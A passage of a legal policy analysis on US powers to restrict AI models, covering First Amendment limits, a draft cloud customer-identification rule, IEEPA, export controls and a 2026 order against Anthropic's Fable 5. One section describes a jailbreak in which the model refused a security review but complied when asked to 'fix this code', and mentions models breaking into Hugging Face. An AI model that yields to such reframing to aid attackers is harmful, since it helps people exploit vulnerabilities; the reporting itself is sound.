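*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports that argument well. A website had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued under a federal law against such tools. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech, even though it could run on a machine. But the court treated the law as content-neutral because the law aimed at what the program did, and it upheld an order to take the program down. A government lawyer could use the same reasoning to defend a rule about hacking ability, even while conceding that weights are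 speech.

The government would also need evidence that the danger is more than conjecture. OpenAI's models provided it when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Unlike IEEPA, the First Amendment does not require the danger to be foreign.

The developer would answer that *Corley* involved a law passed by Congress and a judge who had examined the particular program, whereas a pre-release order makes everyone wait for an official's permission. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to such a system for encryption code.

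Mark and Scher think a licensing regime for models could survive as what they call an administrative prior restraint if it has procedural safeguards. They compare it to the approval of aircraft and medicines, but this comparison doesn't account for the fact that models, unlike aircraft, produce text about politics. Mark and Scher are more cautious about classifying AI research, which they regard as a classic prior restraint that only a direct, immediate and irreparable danger could justify.

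Their conclusion about licensing is plausible for a new statute with deadlines and a route to court, but IEEPA has neither. It lets the president act through licences but does not say how quickly an official must decide or what an applicant must prove. An order could supply those rules by giving the NSA 30 days to decide, publishing the standard and requiring the government to justify a refusal before a judge. Keeping the tests classified, as the June order does for its voluntary review, would make a compulsory scheme much harder to defend, because neither the developer nor the public could tell whether officials were applying the standard fairly.

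A court would also look for retaliation. According to EFF, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions that followed. An order against one developer would be vulnerable for the same reason if officials had been attacking the developer's public positions, even if a neutral rule for the whole industry would have been lawful.

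### How the five orders fare under free speech law

These estimates assume that each order has passed the other two tests and that officials have left a careful public record with no hostile remarks about the developer.

| Order | Chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge |
|---|---|
| Domestic halt | About 40% |
| Open-weight ban | About 55% |
| Foreign cut-off, for named countries | About 75% |
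| Foreign cut-off, for all foreigners abroad | About 60% |
| Foreign-model ban, for the app | About 65% |
| Foreign-model ban, for the weights | About 45% |
| Cloud identification rule | About 95% |

The domestic halt most resembles a general licensing requirement for publishing, and it would keep the model from every American. A firm 30-day limit, a published standard and quick access to a judge might raise its chance of surviving First Amendment review to about 60%. An indefinite halt would have a chance well below 40%.

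The open-weight ban has a slightly better chance of surviving because weights may not be speech and Americans could still use Meta's model through its app. The best plaintiffs would be researchers who need the weights to study the model. If the ban also covered the research paper and source code, its chance of surviving would fall to perhaps 20%, since the First Amendment plainly protects the paper and, under *Junger*, also protects the code.

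Cutting off foreign customers is easier to defend because foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. That rule does not cover a German engineer living in Ohio, so an order based on citizenship instead of location would be noticeably harder to defend. Anthropic could still claim its own right to speak to foreigners, and that claim gets stronger as the order covers more harmless customers.

For the foreign-model ban, the app and the weights differ mainly because the app collects users' data. Commerce could defend a ban on DeepSeek's app with the reasoning in *Garland*, especially if the ban let the service continue on American-controlled servers. To ban downloaded weights, Commerce would need another reason unrelated to the model's views, such as evidence of sabotaged code. If the stated reason were Chinese propaganda, either ban would probably fail strict scrutiny.

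The cloud identification rule barely restricts speech. Amazon would have to check who its foreign customers are and report their large training runs, but the customers could still train and publish what they liked.

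## Conditions on cloud providers: identifying foreign customers

The cloud identification rule closely follows a draft regulation that the Commerce Department published under IEEPA in January 2024. The draft would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report the largest AI models those customers trained. Commerce has apparently never finalized it. It is still the most detailed attempt to apply the act to the making of AI models, and it avoids most of the legal problems that a halt would face.

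### From hacking sanctions to training runs

President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in Executive Order 13694 of 1 April 2015, which let the Treasury freeze hackers' property. The order did little about the servers that foreign hackers often rent from American companies and quickly replace with new ones after an attack.

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984 under the same emergency. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) cites IEEPA as his authority. According to Steptoe's *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers IaaS New Know Your Customer Requirements*, the order required Commerce to write rules making providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) identify their foreign customers, and to work with other agencies on "special measures" against foreigners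 who use these services for attacks. IaaS providers, such as Amazon's cloud business, rent out processors, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. A ChatGPT subscription probably doesn't qualify, because the subscriber uses OpenAI's software.

President Biden kept the order and added AI to it. In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, he told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreigner used an American provider to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. He also told Commerce to make providers ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden reported the new order to Congress, as IEEPA requires, and presented it as a further step under the 2015 emergency.

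The same order required American developers to report on their own largest models, but Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act. He used IEEPA only where there was a foreign customer, and the statute's foreign-interest requirement would have limited him to those cases anyway.

### What a cloud company would have to do

Commerce set out the details in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The duties would apply to any "U.S. person" that offers IaaS, including American firms that resell another company's computing. Commerce excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers after companies objected that the 2021 order did not cover them. But "U.S. person" includes anyone located in the United States, so the duties may cover foreign companies with American operations, as Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant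 New Regulations On AI Training And IaaS Providers* notes.

Each provider would need a written customer identification program, like those banks use to combat money laundering. The provider would first determine whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If so, the remaining duties would not apply to that account. A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. Five partners with 20% each would fall below the ownership threshold, but any of them who ran the company would still be a beneficial owner.

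From a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect at least:

- the customer's name, address and beneficial owners, and the places where it will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login

The provider would then check this information, using documents or other methods, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It would have to set out in its program when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The 2021 order (Federal Register, 2021) also lists national identification numbers among the records to keep, but Commerce dropped them as an unnecessary burden.

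Foreign resellers, who rent American computing to supply it to someone else, would have to run the same checks, and the American provider would be responsible for making sure they did. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written program, the provider would have ten days to produce it. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

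Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that its program was up to date. The filing would describe how the provider verifies identities and detects large training runs, list its foreign resellers, and account for every foreign customer the provider had not verified. A new provider would have to file before serving any foreign customer.

A provider could gain an exemption from most of these requirements by setting up an approved programme to detect and prevent abuse of its service. Commerce would consider whether the provider shared threat data with other companies and voluntarily helped the police with investigations. The exemption would not cover reports on AI training, and Commerce could withdraw it at any time.

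Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figures assume that all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers also resell cloud computing, which Commerce thought unlikely. The lower cost estimate averages less than $11,000 for each of 25 firms, which is implausibly little for a company the size of Amazon. The range is therefore of little use for weighing the rule's costs against its benefits.

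### When Commerce would learn of a training run

The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction, or of learning about one. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to tell its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. A provider that deliberately ignored signs of a covered transaction would still be treated as knowing about it.

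In Commerce's first example, the transaction is covered once a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model, so the report could be due before training starts. Another example is an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits.

Commerce did not say how large a model would have to be to be covered, and left the technical conditions to later rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* warns that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose. Biden's order had set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations (individual calculations) during training.

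Suppose the Singapore company from the fifth test order rents 20,000 chips from Amazon, and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If the company signs on 1 January and starts training on 1 February, it will finish in late June. Amazon's report to Commerce would be due by 16 January, more than five months before training ends.

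Amazon would know who was paying, how many chips the customer had reserved and for how long. From those figures, it could calculate the maximum number of operations. It might infer from power use and network traffic that the chips were training a model, but it would not normally see the customer's code or data. The report must also cover how the customer protects its model weights and any thefts of weights in the past four years. Only the customer could supply that information, and Amazon could not easily check it.

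A customer could try to avoid notice by renting by the month. In 30 days the 20,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, so no single month's contract would reach the threshold. The proposal covers arrangements that grow into a large training run, but Amazon might not recognise one until the fifth month, when the model was nearly finished. The customer could also split the work between providers, each of which would see only part of it.

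Another gap in Biden's temporary test was that it applied only to training on a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. If each chip's peak is about 10^15, that takes 100,000 chips, so the Singapore company's run would not have qualified. A cluster that did qualify could finish the same run in 29 days. If training began on the day of signing and the customer had gone through a reseller, the model could be complete before the report was due at Commerce. A replacement rule would work better with a threshold based only on total operations and a requirement to report before training begins.

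### Why IEEPA suits this better than a halt

A foreign customer's cloud account involves the foreign interest that IEEPA requires and that a halt on a domestic release would lack. The proposal also stays within the national emergency declared in 2015 because it requires training reports only for models that could assist cyberattacks.

Section 1702(a)(2) clearly supports the timing of the reports. It lets the president demand them "either before, during, or after the completion" of a transaction, which covers a report filed two weeks before a training run starts. Renting out processors is also more plainly a service than providing hosted access to a finished model.

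The major questions doctrine also poses less of a threat. Banks have identified their customers for decades, and OFAC already requires companies to report property they have frozen. A court would find it hard to call a similar duty for cloud companies a new power over the economy, especially since the foreign customer could keep training its model while Commerce reviewed the report.

The government would lose much of this advantage if it also required reports on American customers. It would then need another statute, as Biden did for American developers.

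### Privacy, resellers and American customers

When Trump signed the 2021 order, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to track people who use internet services.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but argued in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* that the training reports conflict with the Stored Communications Act. That law forbids cloud providers to give the government a customer's email address, telephone number or payment details without a subpoena or other legal process, and the proposal would make them do so routinely.

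The Stored Communications Act probably provides the best legal argument against the reports. The government could reply that Congress also authorised demands for information in section 1702(a)(2). But the Stored Communications Act came later, in 1986, and deals specifically with these records, so a court might well prefer it. Commerce could reduce the risk by having providers obtain each foreign customer's consent, which the act allows, or by issuing subpoenas, though these would be slower and would work only once Commerce knew whom to ask about.

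CDT also objected to how much data providers would keep, and said the rule might put them in breach of European privacy law. The login times are the hardest item to defend, because they would show when each customer worked.

The rule would also affect American customers. Commerce said that providers would not have to verify Americans' identities, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, and the proposal requires reasonable diligence about any customer who claims to be American. CDT expected providers to start demanding documents from American users. IEEPA gives the government weaker authority to require checks on Americans, since no foreigner has an interest in, for example, a Denver school's cloud account. The government would have to argue that providers must screen all customers to identify the foreign ones, and a court would probably accept that if the questions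 were brief.

The definition of a "U.S. person" also creates a loophole, because a company organised in Delaware counts as American even if a foreign developer owns it. The provider would have to identify the foreign owners, and the training report would cover work done "on behalf of" a foreigner, so the rules would still apply to a subsidiary that disclosed its parent. But a dishonest subsidiary could avoid them by naming an American as its owner and not mentioning its parent.

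Resellers pose a similar problem. Amazon can collect a written program from a reseller in Dubai, but it has no direct relationship with the reseller's customers and would have to rely on what the reseller told it. Commerce admitted it did not know how many foreign resellers there were. Leaving out foreign subsidiaries may have made the problem worse, because a customer in Singapore could sign with a provider's local subsidiary. That subsidiary might count as a foreign reseller, depending on how the group had arranged its internal contracts.

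### What commenters thought the rule would achieve

Commerce received 21 comments on an early notice in 2021. Some commenters predicted that identity checks would fail because serious hackers know how to avoid them, and others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, repeated the first concern in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), which agrees with the goal but calls the proposed methods ineffective.

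The loss of customers to foreign providers matters more for AI training than for hacking. A hacker needs only one cheap server and a false name, while someone renting 20,000 chips must negotiate a contract and pay a large bill. That makes the larger customer easier to identify, but also valuable enough for a foreign provider to want. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took this into account. It supported customer identification but advised Commerce to delay monitoring AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. This advice is sensible if developers can readily find enough chips elsewhere, though waiting for every ally could leave Commerce with no reports at all.

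The proposed rule also worried small companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, including web hosts and domain registrars. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers* calls the definition of IaaS "expansive" because it includes content delivery networks, proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses. Few of these services could be used to train a large model. Commerce refused to exempt small firms because a hacker can attack from a small host as easily as from a large one. That supports checking customers' identities, but it is a poor reason to make every small host explain how it detects large training runs.

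### Special measures and protected information

Beyond identification, Commerce could impose special measures prohibiting or restricting accounts for a particular foreigner who had repeatedly used American computing for cyberattacks, or for everyone in a country where a significant number of people did so. It would first consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A measure would last up to a year, and Commerce could extend it.

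These measures are a poor tool for stopping a training run. They can be used only in response to malicious cyber activity, and training a powerful model does not qualify by itself. They might also come too late. The proposal's introduction says a determination would take effect after 30 days, but the rule's text says no provider would have to act for 180 days. If the 180-day period applied, the Singapore company could start its 145-day run on the day of the determination and finish five weeks before Amazon had to close the account.

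Closing one hacker's account would raise little difficulty under the informational-materials exception. The measure would end a service, and OFAC's timing rule would also favour the government if the customer were still training its model, because the model would not yet exist. The case is harder if training has finished, because the weights are then a complete file that belongs to a foreigner, and locking the account would stop Amazon from sending them abroad. Officials could avoid that dispute by giving the customer a few days to download its files, but this would let the model leave the country, which may be what they wanted to prevent.

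A ban on a whole country would be much riskier. Foreign newspapers, film sites and messaging services also use American hosting and content delivery networks, and Americans would lose access to those sites and services. The 2020 list of prohibited transactions with TikTok also covered hosting and content delivery, and two judges found that it probably regulated information indirectly. A countrywide ban would have perhaps a 40% chance of surviving in court if it covered everything the proposal calls IaaS, and perhaps 85% if it covered only large clusters of AI chips.

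Commerce weakened its own case by defining a dangerous model to include one that could help with "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation", a criterion that adds very little to the rule. Because the criterion concerns what a model says, a challenger could cite it as proof that the government aimed to control information.

### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the explicit duty to police foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984, from 2021, remained in place, so Commerce could still finish the rules on customer identification and special measures. It could probably also keep some of the reseller rules, because the 2021 order mentions "sub-lessees" of computing.

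AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the 2024 text as proposed but not enacted. By early December 2026, Commerce had apparently neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the draft, so cloud companies have no duties under it. If Commerce revived the draft, it would be prudent to ask for comments again, because the original ones are more than two years old and part of the draft has lost its basis.

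The government has instead turned to export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Under the rule's "know your customer" element, chip suppliers must ask whether the data centre has such customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks.

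The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", about the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed in the earlier example, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore covers far smaller customers than Biden's threshold would have, but only those from a short list of countries. It is aimed at computing abroad, and does not require Amazon to identify a Frankfurt bank that rents servers in Virginia or to tell Commerce what anyone is training.

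IEEPA might have been the safer legal basis. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. IEEPA already covers services to foreigners, so an order under it would not have needed that bill.

### A rule that counts operations to restrict investment

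The Treasury already uses IEEPA to regulate AI according to the amount of computation used to train a model. Its outbound-investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data. Above 10^23 operations, an investor generally has to notify the Treasury. The 20,000 chips in the example would pass the notification threshold in about three and a half hours and the 10^25 limit in two weeks.

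The rule shows that a department can write a workable computing threshold into an IEEPA regulation, which Commerce never did for cloud customers. But the rule restricts only the American investor's money, so the Chinese company may still train the model with other funding and publish it.

### How much a customer check could delay a release

An identification duty could directly delay a release only at the identity check, because a provider could refuse to open an account until it knew who the customer was. The draft includes no waiting period or approval requirement, so once the Singapore company had an account, it could train its model, download the weights and post them while Commerce was still asking questions.

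Commerce would gain time to use some other power. Five months' notice would be enough to investigate the company, consult allies, or prepare an order against it. A president could go further and forbid providers to rent more than a certain amount of computing to any foreigner without a licence, then grant licences only to customers who agreed to have their models tested. This would place a condition on development, but because it would regulate a service to foreign customers, it would be much easier to defend legally than an order against publishing the finished model. The government would still have to justify applying it to customers in friendly countries.

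Neither version would affect OpenAI or Meta, which are American, or a Chinese developer that trains on its own chips in China. The draft rule also would not cover a developer that rented from a cloud company outside the United States, unless that company was reselling American computing. A foreign developer that had already finished its model would need far fewer chips to run it than to train it, and could publish the weights without renting any chips from Amazon.

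## The other route: export-control law and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A president who finds IEEPA too restrictive can turn to export-control law, as the Trump administration did against Anthropic in June 2026. The two bodies of law also overlap, because IEEPA's exception for informational materials excludes certain export-controlled materials. If that exclusion still works, a president could use IEEPA to stop some model weights from leaving the country even if they count as informational materials.

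### An exclusion tied to a repealed act

The exclusion refers to sections 5 and 6 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which let the government control exports for national security and foreign policy, respectively. In August 2018 Congress repealed both sections and passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which authorizes today's controls on civilian items and on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. But Congress left the old section numbers in IEEPA.

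The 1979 act had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse several times, including from August 1994 to November 2000 and from August 2001 until the repeal. During those lapses, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used IEEPA to declare emergencies over foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, and told Commerce to keep its export regulations in force. For most of the 24 years between August 1994 and the repeal, licences to export goods such as machine tools were therefore formally issued under emergency powers.

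The limits of IEEPA therefore applied to ordinary export controls too. Without the exclusion, a company selling missile drawings could have avoided Commerce's controls by calling them information. But the exclusion only covers exports "otherwise controlled" under sections 5 and 6, which had expired. Judges were fairly lenient about such gaps. In *Wisconsin Project v. Department of Commerce* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington let Commerce keep licensing records secret under a provision of the lapsed act, because it thought Congress had meant the system to continue.

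A government lawyer would say the same about ECRA, which replaced the 1979 act and serves the same purpose. ECRA's savings clauses, in 50 U.S.C. 4826, give that argument only limited support. They keep in force the regulations, orders and licences that existed when ECRA passed, until Commerce changes them. An old control on missile parts may therefore still rest on the 1979 act, but a new control on AI weights can't. The clauses also make other laws' references to the 1979 act's list of state sponsors of terrorism point to ECRA instead. A developer would argue that Congress knew how to update a reference and did not update this one.

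The Supreme Court explained in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019) that a law citing another by section number normally adopts that section as it stood when the citing law was passed, but this rule doesn't settle the matter. The government could argue that sections 5 and 6 therefore survive inside IEEPA as a description of the exports Congress wanted to exclude. The developer could answer that an export still has to be "controlled" under one of them, and Commerce has imposed no new controls under either since 2018.

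The developer's reading fits the words better, and Commerce could still control weapons designs under ECRA itself. The government's reading better reflects what Congress was probably trying to do, and there is about a 40% chance that a court would accept it.

Even then, the government would need a control on the weights, and by early December 2026 Commerce apparently had none in force. Commerce could impose one first, but the government would then have much less need for IEEPA.

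A 2024 bill, the ENFORCE Act, would have replaced the outdated reference with one to ECRA. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, it would also have let BIS require licences to export certain AI systems and restrict Americans' work with foreign AI laboratories. The committee warned that BIS lacked "clear legal authority to control the transfer of the AI systems themselves." The bill never became law. If it had, Commerce could have removed a model's protection under IEEPA simply by controlling its export.

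### The control on weights that Commerce never enforced

The Biden administration had tried to control model weights without waiting for Congress. Its AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, which dealt mainly with advanced chips, created export category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It left out published weights. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

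Companies were due to start complying with parts of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). But it didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026 (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). Rozenshtein is therefore mistaken in saying that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office.

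The export control on model weights was still in the regulations, but unenforced, when the government acted against Anthropic. It would have done little to block ordinary customers anyway, because Anthropic doesn't send them its weights.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public version of its Mythos model, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company had tested those safeguards with the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute. A person close to the company told Reuters that the American government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

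At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In such a letter, Commerce privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. Anthropic would need a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick didn't order Anthropic to stop serving Americans. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

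But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone to ensure compliance, while its other models stayed online. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

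That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

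The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He listed the approved organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The export controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

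On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. In the 18 days the controls lasted, the government obtained some of what it might have required through a formal licensing condition.

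### What the jailbreak could do

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

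Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also disputed that officials had genuinely asked for its cooperation and described a 90-minute ultimatum, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2026).

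According to CEPA, the researchers whose work led to the complaint took open-source code with known weaknesses and added deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the paper at Anthropic's request, concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity.

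Her conclusion is plausible, since programmers find and fix flaws every day. But the answer to a harmless-sounding request isn't necessarily harmless. A model that fixes a flaw has usually found it, and a hacker can use that information before other people install the fix. The government published no evidence on the important question of how much Fable 5 helped attackers compared with models already available.

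In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. That suggests the government had some technical basis for acting, but outsiders could not judge how sound it was.

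### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a provision of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) and one of Commerce's export regulations (15 C.F.R. § 744.22).

Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required," so it supports using a private letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. But Commerce had issued ordinary public rules on emerging technologies under the same section, so the new part was probably the private interim control.

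But the power applies only to technology that the government has identified through the process in section 4817(a), which involves several departments and must include public notice and comment. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one.

That answer may be right for most such letters, but it doesn't address the condition in section 4817. In November 2018, Commerce invited comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. The government could cite that list, though inviting comments on it is not the same as identifying Fable 5 as a technology to control.

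Section 744.22 doesn't require this process. It lets BIS demand a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries. Lutnick wrote that he saw such a risk, but he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story.

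The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. A Chinese agency could also open an account through a company in Portugal, which would justify looking beyond China. But the Frankfurt bank has no apparent connection with military intelligence, and a ban on every foreigner is hard to describe as a control on specific exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

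### Whether using a model exports it

ECRA defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. An "item" can be goods, software or technology, and model weights fit at least one of those categories fairly easily. Anthropic would therefore be exporting its weights if it sent them electronically to Frankfurt. Section 744.22 covers all items subject to the export regulations, including those without a specific entry on the control list.

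Hosted access is different because the weights stay where they are. Reddie writes that what crosses borders is "access to capability rather than possession of technology." Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, as the basis for the industry's view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. BIS still had all three on its website in June 2026. The opinions don't prevent the government from changing its position, but they are good evidence of how BIS had understood "export" for years.

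In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed more authority. A judge would give their view limited weight, because a bill passed by only one chamber can't change existing law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already allows.

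Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". If an American company gives such technology to an Indian engineer in California, the regulations treat this as an export to India, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident. An Anthropic engineer on a temporary visa who works directly with the weights may therefore be receiving technology under these rules. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for these controls, but warns that such a rule could keep the researchers best able to fix a jailbreak from working on the model.

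Even that application is open to dispute. The rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code, the form of a program that a processor runs, and weights resemble object code because people can't read them directly. The government could answer that Commerce put weights in category 4E091, where the E stands for technology. The government's reading is probably the better one for employees who can copy or inspect the weights.

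A customer in California who only types questions is much less likely to receive any technology from the model. The Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule explaining that neither a brief look at an item nor potential access to technology necessarily counts as a release. A release must actually reveal the technology, and an ordinary answer from Fable 5 doesn't reveal the model's weights or architecture.

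The government would probably point to the risk of distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also doesn't give a competitor the original weights. The risk would better justify investigating accounts that ask millions of systematic questions than treating every account as a release.

Rozenshtein also suggests that particular answers could be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain other controlled items, and since 2022 some controls have applied to tools and knowledge for breaking into computers. This theory avoids the problem that the model's weights stay in the country, because an answer that teaches a customer in Moscow to build such a tool is sent abroad.

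But it covers far less than Lutnick's order did. He required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify which controlled items their answers might help someone make. To justify a complete foreign ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters failed too often for dangerous answers to be controlled separately from the models. The regulations on hacking tools also make exceptions for finding and reporting vulnerabilities to get them fixed, which might cover some of the behaviour that caused the dispute.

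Anthropic might also have invoked section 734.7, which exempts published software and technology. The Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible way out. The exemption seems a poor fit, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain the model itself. It would help Meta much more with weights it had already posted under a permissive licence. Export-control law, like IEEPA, is therefore weakest against a model that nobody can take back.

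### How hard the order would have been to overturn

The order was plausible enough for Anthropic to take seriously. Congress gave Commerce broad power over technology, expressly allowed it to impose some interim controls by letter, and left much of the judgment about national security to officials. A narrower order limited to access to the weights, or to customers with links to foreign military intelligence, could well have been lawful.

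Commerce also has a rule better suited to some hosted services. Section 744.6 of its regulations covers Americans who support foreign military intelligence in listed countries, including by performing services, and doesn't depend on an export. Commerce could have relied on it in a letter forbidding Anthropic to serve Chinese military hackers, but the rule would not have covered service to a bank in Frankfurt or a student in Ohio.

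The order Lutnick issued probably exceeded Commerce's authority (about 75% confidence). It depended on a broad reading of "export", a doubtful reading of "release" and a very loose connection between military intelligence and the customers it affected. Its reliance on section 4817 was a further problem because the identification process was missing.

The order would have been harder to block in court than those weaknesses suggest. Section 4821 exempts most actions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions. A developer therefore could not simply argue, as TikTok did, that Commerce had acted arbitrarily or ignored a milder measure.

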